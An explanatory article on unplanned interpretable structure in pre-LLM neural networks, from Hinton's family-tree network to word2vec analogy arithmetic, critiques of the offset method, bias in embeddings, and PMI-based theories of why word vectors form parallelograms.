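# Unplanned learned structure in neural networks before large language models

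## How a network comes to hold structure nobody specified

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a line of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next letter. Its designers choose the layout of the calculation and how to score the output, but not the thousands or billions of numbers on which the calculation depends. An automatic procedure called training adjusts those numbers on examples until the score is good. The finished program therefore contains a great deal that no one wrote, and a person learns almost nothing from reading its numbers one by one.

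Between the 1980s and about 2021, researchers who examined trained networks repeatedly found parts they could interpret. One network was trained only to predict the next character of product reviews, yet a single unit inside it tracked whether the review was favourable. Another was trained to recognise scenes and developed detectors for objects. Unplanned structure is an organised, interpretable part of a network that the training objective did not specify and the designers did not build in.

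Most of these findings came before GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Two came in 2021, when researchers examined CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, and the chess program AlphaZero. CLIP and AlphaZero belong with the older cases because, like the other networks, they are not large language models, the very large text predictors behind today's chatbots.

### Training by gradient descent

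A network consists of units, which many papers call neurons, arranged in layers. For a given input, each unit produces one number, called its activation. The input sets the activations of the bottom layer, the top layer gives the output, and the layers in between are called hidden layers. Each connection from a lower unit to a higher one has a weight, a number that determines the sign and strength of the lower unit's effect on the higher one.

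Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, gave a compact account of the procedure. Unit $j$ first adds up what reaches it,

$$x_j = \sum_i y_i w_{ji},$$

where $y_i$ is the activation of a lower unit $i$ and $w_{ji}$ is the weight between the two. It then squashes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

$$y_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x_j}}.$$

Training also needs a quantity to improve, and this is the training objective. In the 1986 paper it is an error to make as small as possible,

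$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c \sum_j (y_{j,c} - d_{j,c})^2,$$

where $c$ runs over the training examples, $j$ runs over the output units, and $d$ is the activation that the output unit ought to have had. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, how much $E$ would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step the other way: $\Delta w = -\varepsilon\, \partial E/\partial w$. One pass through all the examples is a sweep. Training usually takes hundreds or thousands of them.

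The difficulty lies with the hidden units, because no example comes with a desired value for them. Back-propagation gets round this by working downwards from the output. For an output unit the derivative of the error is just $y - d$. For a hidden unit $i$ it is

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial y_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_j}\, w_{ji},$$

a sum of the corrections due at the units above, each multiplied by the connecting weight. So the only signal that reaches a hidden unit is whether a little more or a little less activation would have lowered the error at the output. Nothing in the formula mentions what the unit should stand for.

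### What the objective leaves open

A representation is the pattern of activations by which a network encodes an input. The error $E$ measures only the network's outputs, so any pattern of hidden activations that produces the right outputs gives the same error.

For a tiny network in the same paper, Rumelhart and colleagues specified the right answers but not the weights that would produce them. The network had six input units, each on or off, and had to indicate whether the row of six read the same in both directions. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows, it had learned a solution with only two hidden units. The weights from mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical row cancelled to zero and left both hidden units off. The sizes were in the ratio 1:2:4, which gives each of the eight possible half-rows its own total that only the matching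 half can cancel.

Gradient descent does not always produce such orderly structure. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that each draw one picture, taking a pixel's position as input and giving its colour as output. Because the input is only a position, a researcher can plot each hidden unit's activation over all positions and view it as a picture. One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, an evolutionary search with no fixed target. The other learned to copy that skull by gradient descent. The two outputs matched, but the hidden units looked very different. In the evolved network, each regularity of the image tended to appear once and separately from the others, while in the copy the regularities were fragmented and mixed together.

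Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models are disordered inside in the same way, but a single image of a skull can't confirm or refute that. Their comparison does show that a network's output, even on every possible input, does not determine its internal structure. Tidy structure in a trained network therefore needs an explanation.

### The family-tree network

The clearest early example is in Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), which used two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian, with the same shape. Christopher and Penelope, at the top of the English tree, correspond to Roberto and Maria in the Italian one, and the grandchildren Colin and Charlotte correspond to Alfonso and Sophia. Hinton used twelve relations: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece.

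The network received a person and a relation and had to produce the person or people who completed the fact. Given "Colin" and "has-aunt", the right output was Margaret and Jennifer. The trees yield 104 such questions. Eight have two answers, which is presumably why later work on the same trees counts 112 facts. Hinton trained the network on 100 questions and held out the other four. Because the task is to predict the third term of a three-term string, he much later began calling the model a "little language model", as R&D World reported.

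Each of the 24 people and 12 relations had its own input unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this one-unit-per-item scheme a local representation. It makes every pair of people equally similar, so the input for Colin is no closer to Charlotte's than to Roberto's. Hinton chose it for that reason, to remove any cue that might suggest the right features. The 24 person units fed six hidden units, and the 12 relation units fed another six. These two groups fed a layer of twelve, which fed a layer of six, which fed 24 output units, one for each possible answer. By a simple count, that makes 576 connections, few enough to inspect by eye.

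After 1,500 sweeps the network answered all 100 training questions correctly, as expected. The six units that encoded the person were more interesting. Unit 1 mostly separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position in the family tree had nearly the same code.

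The network learns these traits because it has to represent twenty-four people with six units, and the most useful code for the layers above is one that makes the regularities of the trees easy to express. In these trees, a person's aunt always has the same nationality as the person and is always one generation above. A network whose code contains nationality and generation can apply that rule to Colin, Charlotte, Alfonso and Sophia without storing a separate fact for each. For Colin, the rule leaves his aunts, Margaret and Jennifer, but also his mother, Victoria, so some further feature has to exclude her. Hinton used the term "micro-inference" for a step like this, in which a few features of the person and the relation together imply a feature of the answer.

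None of the six person units encoded sex, though it is an obvious trait to a human. Hinton argued that each of the twelve relation words already fixes the sex of the answer, so the sex of the person asked about adds nothing. One of the six relation units encoded only the sex of the answer. He also argued that the pressure to encode a person's sex would have been greater if the relations had included "spouse", but he did not test this. His explanation fits the mechanism well, because the hidden layer came to encode whatever helped lower the error on these particular questions.

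### Five questions for every case

The findings about later networks differ in almost every detail and rest on very different amounts of evidence, but we can compare them by asking the same five questions about each.

1. What did the training objective score?
2. What were the researchers looking for?
3. How did they locate the structure?
4. Does the network use it, or can an observer merely read it off?
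5. How far does the finding hold on other data?

In the family trees task, the objective scored only whether the network named the right people. Hinton's paper makes clear that he also wanted to show that a learning procedure could find similar patterns for similar concepts without help. In earlier demonstrations of sensible generalisation, an experimenter had chosen those patterns. Hinton tried several procedures before settling on back-propagation.

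He found the structure by reading the weights, which is feasible with only 24 per unit. In larger networks researchers need other tools. They can collect dataset examples, the inputs that activate a given unit most strongly, and look for what those inputs have in common. They can also train a probe, a simple model, usually linear, that predicts a concept from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network represents the concept. For example, the input layer of the family-tree network has one unit per person, so a weighted sum of those units can reproduce any division of the 24 people, even one by length of name.

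Researchers need a different kind of experiment to show that the network uses this structure. In an ablation, they switch off a unit, or a weighted combination of units, and see what the network can no longer do. They can also force a unit to a chosen value and check whether the output changes as predicted. If unit 1 encodes nationality, setting it to its Italian value while asking for Colin's aunts should produce Gina and Angela, the aunts of Alfonso.

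Hinton reported no such test, but he had some indirect evidence that the network used the structure. During training he shrank every weight by 0.2% after each change, so a weight could stay large only if it kept helping to reduce the error. On each of the four withheld questions, the network also tended slightly to activate the corresponding person in the other family tree, which is what one would expect if it uses the same mechanism for both families and a nationality signal to tell them apart.

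The network's record on new data is mixed. Hinton trained it twice from different random starting weights, and it answered all four withheld questions correctly in one run and three in the other. Luck is an implausible explanation because a correct answer required all 24 output units to fall on the proper side of 0.5. Simple association is also implausible, since the person in each test question had appeared in training only with other answers, and a method that relied on direct correlations would have favoured those. But the network had trained on 100 of the 104 questions. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton later conceded that the 1986 system generalised poorly when many facts were missing. Their replacement usually completed all 112 facts after training without 28 of them, but it had a built-in rule for combining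 people and relations.

The evidence that each unit encodes a single trait is weaker still. cybertronai's *Family trees / kinship task*, an informal rerun, again found nationality, generation and branch in the six-unit code, but each trait was spread over several units. Three units separated English from Italian, and two of those also helped to distinguish the branches. The rerun is weak evidence as a replication, because it drew the trees differently, changed the squashing function and the error measure, and misquotes the original test score. Still, the spreading is unsurprising, because Hinton himself noticed that shrinking the weights sometimes led two units to take the same role, each with weights half the size, when one unit would have been enough. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists gradient descent's tendency to produce shared, overlapping encodings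 among the main lessons of 1980s research.

### Degrees of planning, and the difference between structure and capability

The family-tree result was partly a product of design. Hinton's *Connectionist Learning Procedures* describes building internal representations as a major goal of the field. He chose a domain with two identical trees and made the network encode 24 people in six units. Anyone who had drawn the trees could have guessed that generation and nationality would be useful, but he did not specify either in the inputs, the outputs or the error. Learned structure can therefore be unplanned to different degrees. A designer can leave a concept out of the objective and still make it likely through the choice of data or layout, and a researcher can expect some structure without knowing which. The least planned cases are findings that the people who trained the network had not been looking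 for at all.

Unplanned structure also differs from unplanned capability. A capability is something a person can get a system to do, such as answer a withheld question about an aunt, while structure is something inside the network, such as a hidden unit whose activation follows a person's generation. Networks with the same capability can differ in structure, as the two skull networks of Kumar and colleagues did, with the same output and very different insides. A probe may also find a concept that plays no part in anything the network does. In the family-tree network, structure and capability are probably linked, since the withheld answers are hard to explain without some shared code for the two families, but the weights alone do not prove it.

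## Word analogies as vector arithmetic

Neural language models, which predict words from other words, represent words much as Hinton's network represented the people in his family trees. Each word has its own input unit, and the rest of the network receives only the weights leading out of that unit. These weights form a list of numbers, or vector, called the word's embedding.

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took embeddings from a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time and carries its hidden activations over from each word to the next. At step $t$ it computes

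$$s(t) = f(U\,w(t) + W\,s(t-1)), \qquad y(t) = g(V\,s(t)).$$

Here $w(t)$ is a list with a 1 for the current word and a 0 for every other word, $s(t)$ is the hidden layer, $f$ is the squashing function from the 1986 back-propagation paper, and $g$ turns the output totals into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Multiplying $U$ by $w(t)$ picks out one column of $U$, the current word's embedding. Training raised the probability the network gave to each next word in 320 million words of broadcast news. The objective contained nothing about grammar, meaning or relations between words.

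### The offset method

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig found that pairs of words in the same relation tend to differ by roughly the same vector. Subtracting "apples" from "apple" gives about the same result as subtracting "cars" from "car". This difference is the vector offset. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", their method adds the offset between the first two words to the third, and then looks for the word that lies closest in direction:

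$$y = x_b - x_a + x_c, \qquad w^* = \arg\max_w \frac{x_w \cdot y}{\lVert x_w\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. It equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose that in a toy embedding "man" is (4, 0, 1), "woman" is (4, 0, 3), "king" is (4, 3, 1), "queen" is (4, 3, 3) and "bread" is (1, 0, 4). To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", the method adds the offset from "man" to "woman", (0, 0, 2), to "king", which gives (4, 3, 3). The cosine similarity of this point to "queen" is 1.00, to "king" 0.94, to "woman" 0.86, to "man" 0.79 and to "bread" 0.67. The answer is "queen", with "king" a close second. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, none with a labelled meaning, and the method scales each embedding to length 1 before the arithmetic, a step this example skips.

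To test the vectors systematically, the researchers built 8,000 questions about word forms, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", from common adjectives, nouns and verbs. Their best vectors, which combined those of several networks into 1,600 numbers per word, answered 39.6% correctly, compared with a small fraction of one percent for random guessing. The score was 62.2% on verbs but only 23.9% on adjectives. Vectors from latent semantic analysis, an older technique based on word counts, scored at most 16.5% after training on the same text.

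Mikolov and colleagues tested how well the vectors captured meaning with a task from SemEval-2012, a public evaluation of language software. The task is to rate how well a pair such as dish and bowl exemplifies the relation between clothing and shirt, and its test portion covers 69 relations. Rankings from the best recurrent vectors had an average correlation of 0.275 with the reference rankings, against 0.230 for the best earlier system. A correlation of 0.275 is weak, but the earlier system was built for the task, while they had neither trained nor tuned their network for it. They described both results as by-products of learning to predict text.

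### From by-product to design goal

The linear regularities among words were at first a by-product, but within the year researchers were designing models to preserve them. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) developed new architectures for this purpose and tried to maximise the accuracy of these vector operations. This was the first paper on word2vec, the software that made word embeddings popular.

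The continuous bag-of-words and skip-gram models both drop the hidden layer, which had taken up most of the computing time. The continuous bag-of-words model averages the vectors of the surrounding words to predict the word in the middle, while the skip-gram model predicts the surrounding words from the middle one. To compare the models, the researchers wrote a larger test, usually called the Google analogy test, with 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic questions in fourteen categories. They listed word pairs by hand and combined them at random to form questions. For example, 68 American cities paired with their states produced about 2,500 questions. An answer counted as correct only if it was the exact word expected.

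With the same training text and 640 numbers per word, the percentages correct were:

| Model | Semantic questions | Syntactic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9 | 36 |
| Feedforward network | 23 | 53 |
| Continuous bag-of-words | 24 | 64 |
| Skip-gram | 55 | 59 |

A larger skip-gram model, trained on six billion words of Google News, reached 65.6% accuracy overall. The sample answers include many errors. With Japan and sushi as the example pair, Germany yields "bratwurst" but France yields "tapas", and with copper and Cu as the pair, uranium yields "plutonium".

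The analogies in word2vec are less accidental than those in the recurrent network. Its training objective still scored only the prediction of nearby words, but its designers chose between architectures by their analogy scores. A model without a hidden layer might also produce linear structure simply because its own arithmetic is nearly linear. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) raised this objection themselves in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. They replied that the recurrent network is highly non-linear and that its vectors also improve on the task with more data. The reply seems sound as a defence of the offsets, which appeared in the recurrent network before word2vec was designed and which later work traces to the statistics of which words occur together, but word2vec's high analogy scores owe more to its designers' choices.

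### The missing answers

In practice, the offset method also excludes the three words in the question from its search, a step Mikolov and colleagues mentioned in a parenthesis in the first word2vec paper. For "man is to woman as king is to what?", the program cannot answer "man", "woman" or "king".

When Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, lifted the rule excluding the question words for skip-gram vectors trained on web text and Wikipedia, the method stopped working. The nearest word was the third word of the question, to which the method adds the offset, in 93% of cases, and the second word in another 5%. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) later found that lifting the rule reduced the accuracy of the public Google News vectors on the Google test from 0.74 to 0.21. Linzen granted that a human solver would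 also exclude the question words, but argued that once the exclusion is built into the program, its success is no longer good evidence about the geometry of the vectors.

The toy vectors show that the method can return the expected word even when the two pairs have no direction in common. If "queen" moves from (4, 3, 3) to (3, 4, 1) and the other vectors stay the same, the offset from "king" to "queen" becomes (−1, 1, 0), at right angles to the offset from "man" to "woman". The method still computes (4, 3, 3), whose cosine similarity is 0.94 to "king", 0.91 to the displaced "queen" and 0.67 to "bread". With "king" excluded, the method returns "queen" only because it is near "king", and the answer is scored as correct.

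Linzen measured how often this might happen by running the search without the offset. For plurals, taking the nearest neighbour of the third word was right 70% of the time, because a plural such as "bananas" is usually the closest word to its singular. Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it was right 45% of the time. He also reversed the questions. A consistent offset ought to work equally well in both directions, but accuracy on American cities and their states fell from 69% to 17% when the question ran from state to city. That test is a little unfair, since many cities share a state and their offsets can't all be equal. But each country is paired with only one capital, and accuracy on the most common pairs still fell from 90% to 53%.

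These shortcuts explain only part of the method's accuracy. Across all categories, the full method scored 0.60 on Linzen's middle set of vectors. Choosing the nearest neighbour of the third word scored only about 0.24, and a search that used the second and third words but ignored the first scored about 0.31. The offset therefore adds to the accuracy, though in some categories much less than the headline figure suggests.

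Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, reached a similar conclusion using the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a harder set of 98,000 questions covering forty relations. Accuracy fell steadily as the answer lay further from the words in the question. They also noted that the exclusion rule makes some questions impossible. For example, the right answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" is "white", which the program is not allowed to give.

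### What survives a better test

Neither critique settles whether the vectors lack the regularity or the test fails to measure it. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) tried to distinguish these two possibilities in *Analogies minus analogy test*.

They began by working out why the third word keeps coming back. Rogers and colleagues had suggested that offsets are too short to move the sum away from it. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar found that offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves, so the trouble has to be their direction. Write $d$ for the right answer and scale all the word vectors to length 1. The sum $c + (b - a)$ is then closer to $d$ than to $c$ only if

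$$(b-a)\cdot(d-c) > 1 - c\cdot d.$$

The left side grows as the two offsets become more parallel, and the right side grows with the distance between $c$ and $d$. If the two offsets are equally long, the condition holds only when the cosine between them is above 0.5, which means an angle of less than 60 degrees. Real offsets rarely meet this condition. In the Google News vectors, the average cosine between offsets of the same relation was 0.295 for inflections such as plurals and past tenses, and lower for every other kind of relation. Offsets can therefore have noticeably similar directions and still fail the test when the question words are allowed as answers.

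But the offsets would share some direction even if the vectors encoded no relation. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, then the offset from France to Beijing is roughly parallel to the one from China to Paris. If the space encodes "capital of", the true offsets should be more parallel to each other than offsets between mismatched countries and capitals. Fournier and colleagues measured this with a pairing consistency score. They shuffled the pairs within each relation fifty times and calculated how well the similarity between offsets separates true pairs from shuffled ones. The score amounts to the chance that two true offsets, picked at random, are more parallel than two shuffled ones. A value of 0.5 means the pairing makes no difference.

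Their results for the Google News vectors on the Bigger Analogy Test Set were:

| Type of relation | Accuracy, question words excluded | Accuracy, question words allowed | Average cosine between offsets | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (follow, follows) | 0.686 | 0.099 | 0.295 | 0.851 |
| Word formation (bake, baker) | 0.158 | 0.005 | 0.156 | 0.679 |
| World knowledge (Athens, Greece) | 0.198 | 0.203 | 0.198 | 0.559 |
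| Word meaning (sofa, couch) | 0.063 | 0.006 | 0.031 | 0.539 |

Accuracy falls in every row except world knowledge, presumably because that group includes questions, such as the one about snow and sugar, whose correct answer is one of the question words.

The regularities are real, but they are stronger for inflections and word formation than for world knowledge. Inflections do well on this score, and word formation does much better than its analogy accuracy would suggest. World knowledge, the group that includes the well-known capitals, is barely above chance, and most of its parallelism is the kind that comes from clusters. Random re-pairing lowers its average cosine only from 0.198 to 0.170, compared with a drop from 0.295 to 0.111 for inflections. The world knowledge group averages ten relations, including animal noises, so capitals alone may do better. Vectors from GloVe, a different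 algorithm, gave a similar pattern, with scores of 0.860 for inflections and 0.623 for world knowledge.

These experiments show what an observer can compute from the vectors. None of them tested whether the recurrent network itself adds offsets when it predicts a word.

### Gender in the vectors

Embeddings also contained unwanted associations. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, searched the Google News vectors for pairs of words whose difference was parallel to that between "she" and "he". They kept only pairs of fairly similar words and had ten American crowd workers judge each of 150 of these pairs. At least five of the ten judged 72 pairs appropriate, such as queen and king, and 29 stereotypical, such as sewing and carpentry or nurse and surgeon.

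The title analogy came from the ordinary offset method, and Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot objected to this sort of example. The exclusion rule prevents the program from answering "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor", so they considered it unfair to call the vectors biased for not producing that answer. Without the rule, the doctor analogy returned "doctor" and the programmer analogy returned "computer programmer". The rule also prevents "king" from being the answer in the analogy that yields "queen", so anyone who rejects "homemaker" on these grounds should be equally wary of "queen".

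Nissim and colleagues also showed how much an analogy result can depend on what the researcher hopes to find. Another team, looking for racial bias, published "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". They had entered the question the wrong way round by mistake, and their actual result was "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They had picked a striking word from a list of candidates, and even the list for the opposite question contained one.

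Nissim and colleagues did not deny that embeddings encode human biases, and there is good evidence for these biases that does not rely on analogy searches. Bolukbasi and colleagues placed occupations along the line from "she" to "he". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were near the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protege were near the "he" end. The positions correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job is, and at 0.81 with the positions in GloVe vectors trained on web pages. Simply counting how often words appear together would not give this result. "Male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", because writers mention what is unusual, yet the vector for "nurse" lies closer to the female words.

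Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, borrowed their method from psychology. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people pair words from different groups, and takes faster pairing as a sign of association. Their version replaces reaction time with cosine similarity. For a word $w$ and two sets of attribute words $A$ and $B$, say career words and family words, it computes

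$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(a,w) - \operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(b,w),$$

and then compares the average of $s$ over one group of target words, such as male names, with the average over another, such as female names. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of $s$ over all the target words gives an effect size. Career words turned out closer to male names and family words closer to female ones. Across a range of such tests, Caliskan and colleagues reproduced biases that psychologists had already measured in people. The sizes need some caution: *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof that the test systematically overestimates bias.

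Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. From ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", they extracted a single direction, $g$, that accounted for most of the variation in the differences between the paired words. For each word that should be neutral, they then subtracted its component along that direction, $w - (w\cdot g)\,g$, and rescaled the result to length 1. This resembles an ablation, but it alters the vectors, not a working network. The edited vectors produced fewer stereotyped analogies and still did well on standard tests of word similarity and analogy. But some bias doesn't depend on a word's position between "she" and "he". In the original vectors, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", though neither sport's name is gendered by definition. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg argued in 2019 that such debiasing methods cover up the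 bias in word embeddings without removing it.

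## Why word vectors form parallelograms

When the offset from "man" to "woman" equals the offset from "king" to "queen", the four vectors form the corners of a parallelogram. The training objective does not reward that shape. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, also found it surprising because word2vec learns only from pairs of words that appear near each other, whereas an analogy relates four words. The best explanation so far, which took researchers about twelve years to work out, attributes the parallelograms mostly to the text, with the network playing a fairly small part.

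### The table behind word2vec

Suppose a program slides a window a few words wide along a large body of text and records every pair of words that falls inside it. Let $P(i,j)$ be the share of those pairs that consist of words $i$ and $j$, and let $P(i)$ be the share of the text that is word $i$. In randomly shuffled text, $P(i,j)$ would be about $P(i)P(j)$. The ratio

$$M(i,j) = \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

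therefore measures how much more often two words keep company than chance would have it. If each of two words makes up a thousandth of the text, chance alone would give one such pair in a million. If the real figure is one in 100,000, then $M$ is 10.

The logarithm of $M$ is called the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It is about 2.3 in this example, zero for words that appear together as often as chance predicts, and negative for words that appear together less often than that. Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks introduced PMI to language research in 1990, long before word2vec.

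*Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) showed that negative sampling, the usual way of training the skip-gram model, approximates a table of PMI values. Negative sampling gives each word two vectors, $w$ for when it is the target word and $c$ for when it is context for another word. Training mixes real pairs from the text with $k$ fake pairs for every real one, and the context word in each fake pair is drawn at random. The model estimates the probability that a pair is real as $\sigma(w\cdot c)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$.

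Take one particular pair, which occurs $n$ times in the text and which random drawing produces $f$ times. With $x = w\cdot c$, its contribution to the objective is

$$n\log\sigma(x) + f\log\sigma(-x).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^x = n/f$, so the best $x$ is the log of the odds that the pair is real. If the text yields $N$ pairs in all, then $n = N\,P(w,c)$ and $f = kN\,P(w)P(c)$, and therefore

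$$w\cdot c = \log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)P(c)} - \log k = \mathrm{PMI}(w,c) - \log k.$$

Factorisation means expressing a large table as products of short vectors. Skip-gram factorises the PMI table, shifted by a constant, without building it. The factorisation is exact only if the vectors are long enough for every product $w\cdot c$ to reach its best value independently of the others, and in practice they are far too short. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 words, which makes a table of about 36 billion cells, and they gave each word a vector of at most 1,000 numbers. Training therefore only approximates the table, and the approximation is closest for frequent pairs because they carry the most weight in the objective.

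Levy and Goldberg also skipped the training and used each word's row of PMI values from the table as its vector, with negative values set to zero. These vectors gave correct answers to 65.5% of the questions on the Google analogy test, compared with 61.9% for the best skip-gram vectors, so analogies can work without a neural network. Both figures come from a variant of the offset method that multiplies similarities, and the question words were again excluded as answers. Skip-gram did much better on purely grammatical questions, with 62.7% correct compared with 46.6% for the best table-based vectors. Levy and Goldberg suspected that this was because skip-gram gives more weight to frequent pairs.

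### Ratios, and three attempts to explain them

The factorisation gives vector offsets a definite meaning. Subtract the equation for "king" from the one for "queen", with the same context word $c$ in both, and the shift cancels:

$$(w_{\text{queen}} - w_{\text{king}})\cdot c = \log\frac{P(c\mid\text{queen})}{P(c\mid\text{king})}.$$

The offset from "king" to "queen" records, for every word in the vocabulary, how much more likely that word is to appear near "queen" than near "king". If "her" is thirty times as likely to appear near "queen", then a perfect parallelogram requires it to be thirty times as likely to appear near "woman" as near "man", and the same must hold for "throne", "beard" and every other word. The designers of GloVe had conjectured this equivalence between parallelograms and matching ratios. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018)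 proved it for skip-gram, assuming an exact factorisation and context vectors that span the whole space. The proof does not explain why the ratios should match.

In *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015), Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proposed an earlier theory based on a model of how people produce text. In the model, a "discourse vector" represents the current topic and changes slowly as the text goes on. Each word has a fixed vector, and the word is more likely to appear the better its vector lines up with the discourse vector. Words with similar vectors therefore tend to appear near each other, and this leads to a link between the dot products of word vectors and PMI. The derivation requires word vectors to point evenly in all directions, but Ethayarajh and colleagues cite measurements showing that skip-gram vectors do not. An even spread would also make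 every important pattern in the PMI table about equally strong, whereas in real text some are far stronger than others.

Ethayarajh and colleagues made fewer assumptions about the vectors and looked at the sides of the parallelogram. They defined a shifted version of PMI,

$$\mathrm{csPMI}(x,y) = \mathrm{PMI}(x,y) + \log P(x,y),$$

and showed that the squared distance between two word vectors falls in a straight line as csPMI rises. This requires an exact factorisation, context vectors that are scaled copies of the word vectors, and the same tendency in every word to appear near itself. Word pairs with the same offset must then have the same csPMI. On Wikipedia the prediction holds up moderately well. Across the fourteen categories of the Google test, accuracy was lower where csPMI varied more, with a correlation of −0.70. Capitals of common countries, whose pairs typically occur thousands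 of times, reached 95.4%, while currencies, with a median of 19 occurrences, reached only 9.2%.

Equal opposite sides do not guarantee a parallelogram, however. Allen and Hospedales objected that the inference fails in more than two dimensions, and the current version of the csPMI theorem also requires the four vectors to lie in one plane. That requirement is still not enough. If "man" is at (0, 0), "woman" at (1, 1), "king" at (3, 1) and "queen" at (4, 0), opposite sides are equal, but the offset from "man" to "woman" is at right angles to the offset from "king" to "queen". Matching csPMI values are therefore necessary for a parallelogram but not sufficient.

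Allen and Hospedales started from paraphrase. "King" paraphrases "man" and "royal" if the words found around "king" are distributed like the words found around "man" and "royal" together. They proved that the PMI row of "king" is then the sum of the other two rows plus error terms. One error term measures how imperfect the paraphrase is, and the rest measure how far "man" and "royal" depend on each other statistically. An analogy holds if the same added word turns "man" into "king" and "woman" into "queen". This explanation comes closer to an account of meaning, and it identifies where errors enter. But the proof concerns full PMI rows, so Allen and Hospedales had to assume that word2vec's compression preserves sums. Ethayarajh and colleagues fairly criticized them for offering no systematic evidence of how small the errors are in real text.

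### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, found a simpler reason for the ratios to match. They took their starting point from psychology experiments in which people characterise words by listing features. In their model each word is a list of $d$ attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, and each attribute has the value +1 or −1. The crucial assumption is that every attribute affects a word's company independently of the others, so that

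$$M(i,j) = \prod_{k=1}^{d} P^{(k)}(a_k, b_k),$$

where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the values of attribute $k$ for words $i$ and $j$. In the simplest version, the factor $P^{(k)}$ is $1+s_k$ if the two words agree on the attribute and $1-s_k$ if they differ. The number $s_k$, between 0 and 1, is the attribute's strength.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each term depends on two signs and has at most three different values, one for two pluses, one for two minuses and one for a mixed pair. Three coefficients are enough to write it exactly:

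$$\log P^{(k)}(a,b) = \delta_k + \eta_k(a+b) + \gamma_k\,ab.$$

Now fix a word $i$ and read along its row of the PMI table. Collecting the parts that contain its own attributes gives

$$\log M(i,j) = \underbrace{\sum_k (\delta_k + \eta_k b_k)}_{\text{the same for every } i} + \sum_k a_k\,\underbrace{(\eta_k + \gamma_k b_k)}_{\text{fixed for attribute } k}.$$

A word's row is an affine function of its attributes, meaning it is a common part plus or minus one fixed vector for each attribute. Switching an attribute from −1 to +1 always adds the same vector to the row, whatever the word's other attributes are, so the word vectors form parallelograms.

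With two attributes there are four words. Suppose royal has strength 0.6 and female 0.2, numbers chosen only for illustration. "King" and "queen" agree on the first and differ on the second, so $M$ is 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28, and the PMI is 0.247. The full PMI table is:

| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.652 | 0.247 | −0.734 | −1.139 |
| woman | 0.247 | 0.652 | −1.139 | −0.734 |
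| king | −0.734 | −1.139 | 0.652 | 0.247 |
| queen | −1.139 | −0.734 | 0.247 | 0.652 |

Subtracting the "man" row from the "woman" row gives (−0.405, 0.405, −0.405, 0.405). Subtracting "king" from "queen" gives exactly the same vector. The number 0.405 is log(1.2/0.8) and depends only on the strength of the female attribute.

Keeping only the leading eigenvectors of such a table gives short embeddings. An eigenvector here is a pattern with one number per word, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. In this example, the patterns are a constant, one for "royal" and one for "female". The constant is the same for all four words, so it can be left out. The remaining coordinates are (0.83, −0.45) for "king", (0.83, 0.45) for "queen", (−0.83, −0.45) for "man" and (−0.83, 0.45) for "woman". Then king − man + woman is (0.83, 0.45), which is exactly the vector for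 "queen". If the embedding keeps only the royal coordinate, "king" and "queen" have the same vector and the analogy has no unique answer. Each additional dimension adds the next strongest attribute, which is why accuracy rises with the number of dimensions.

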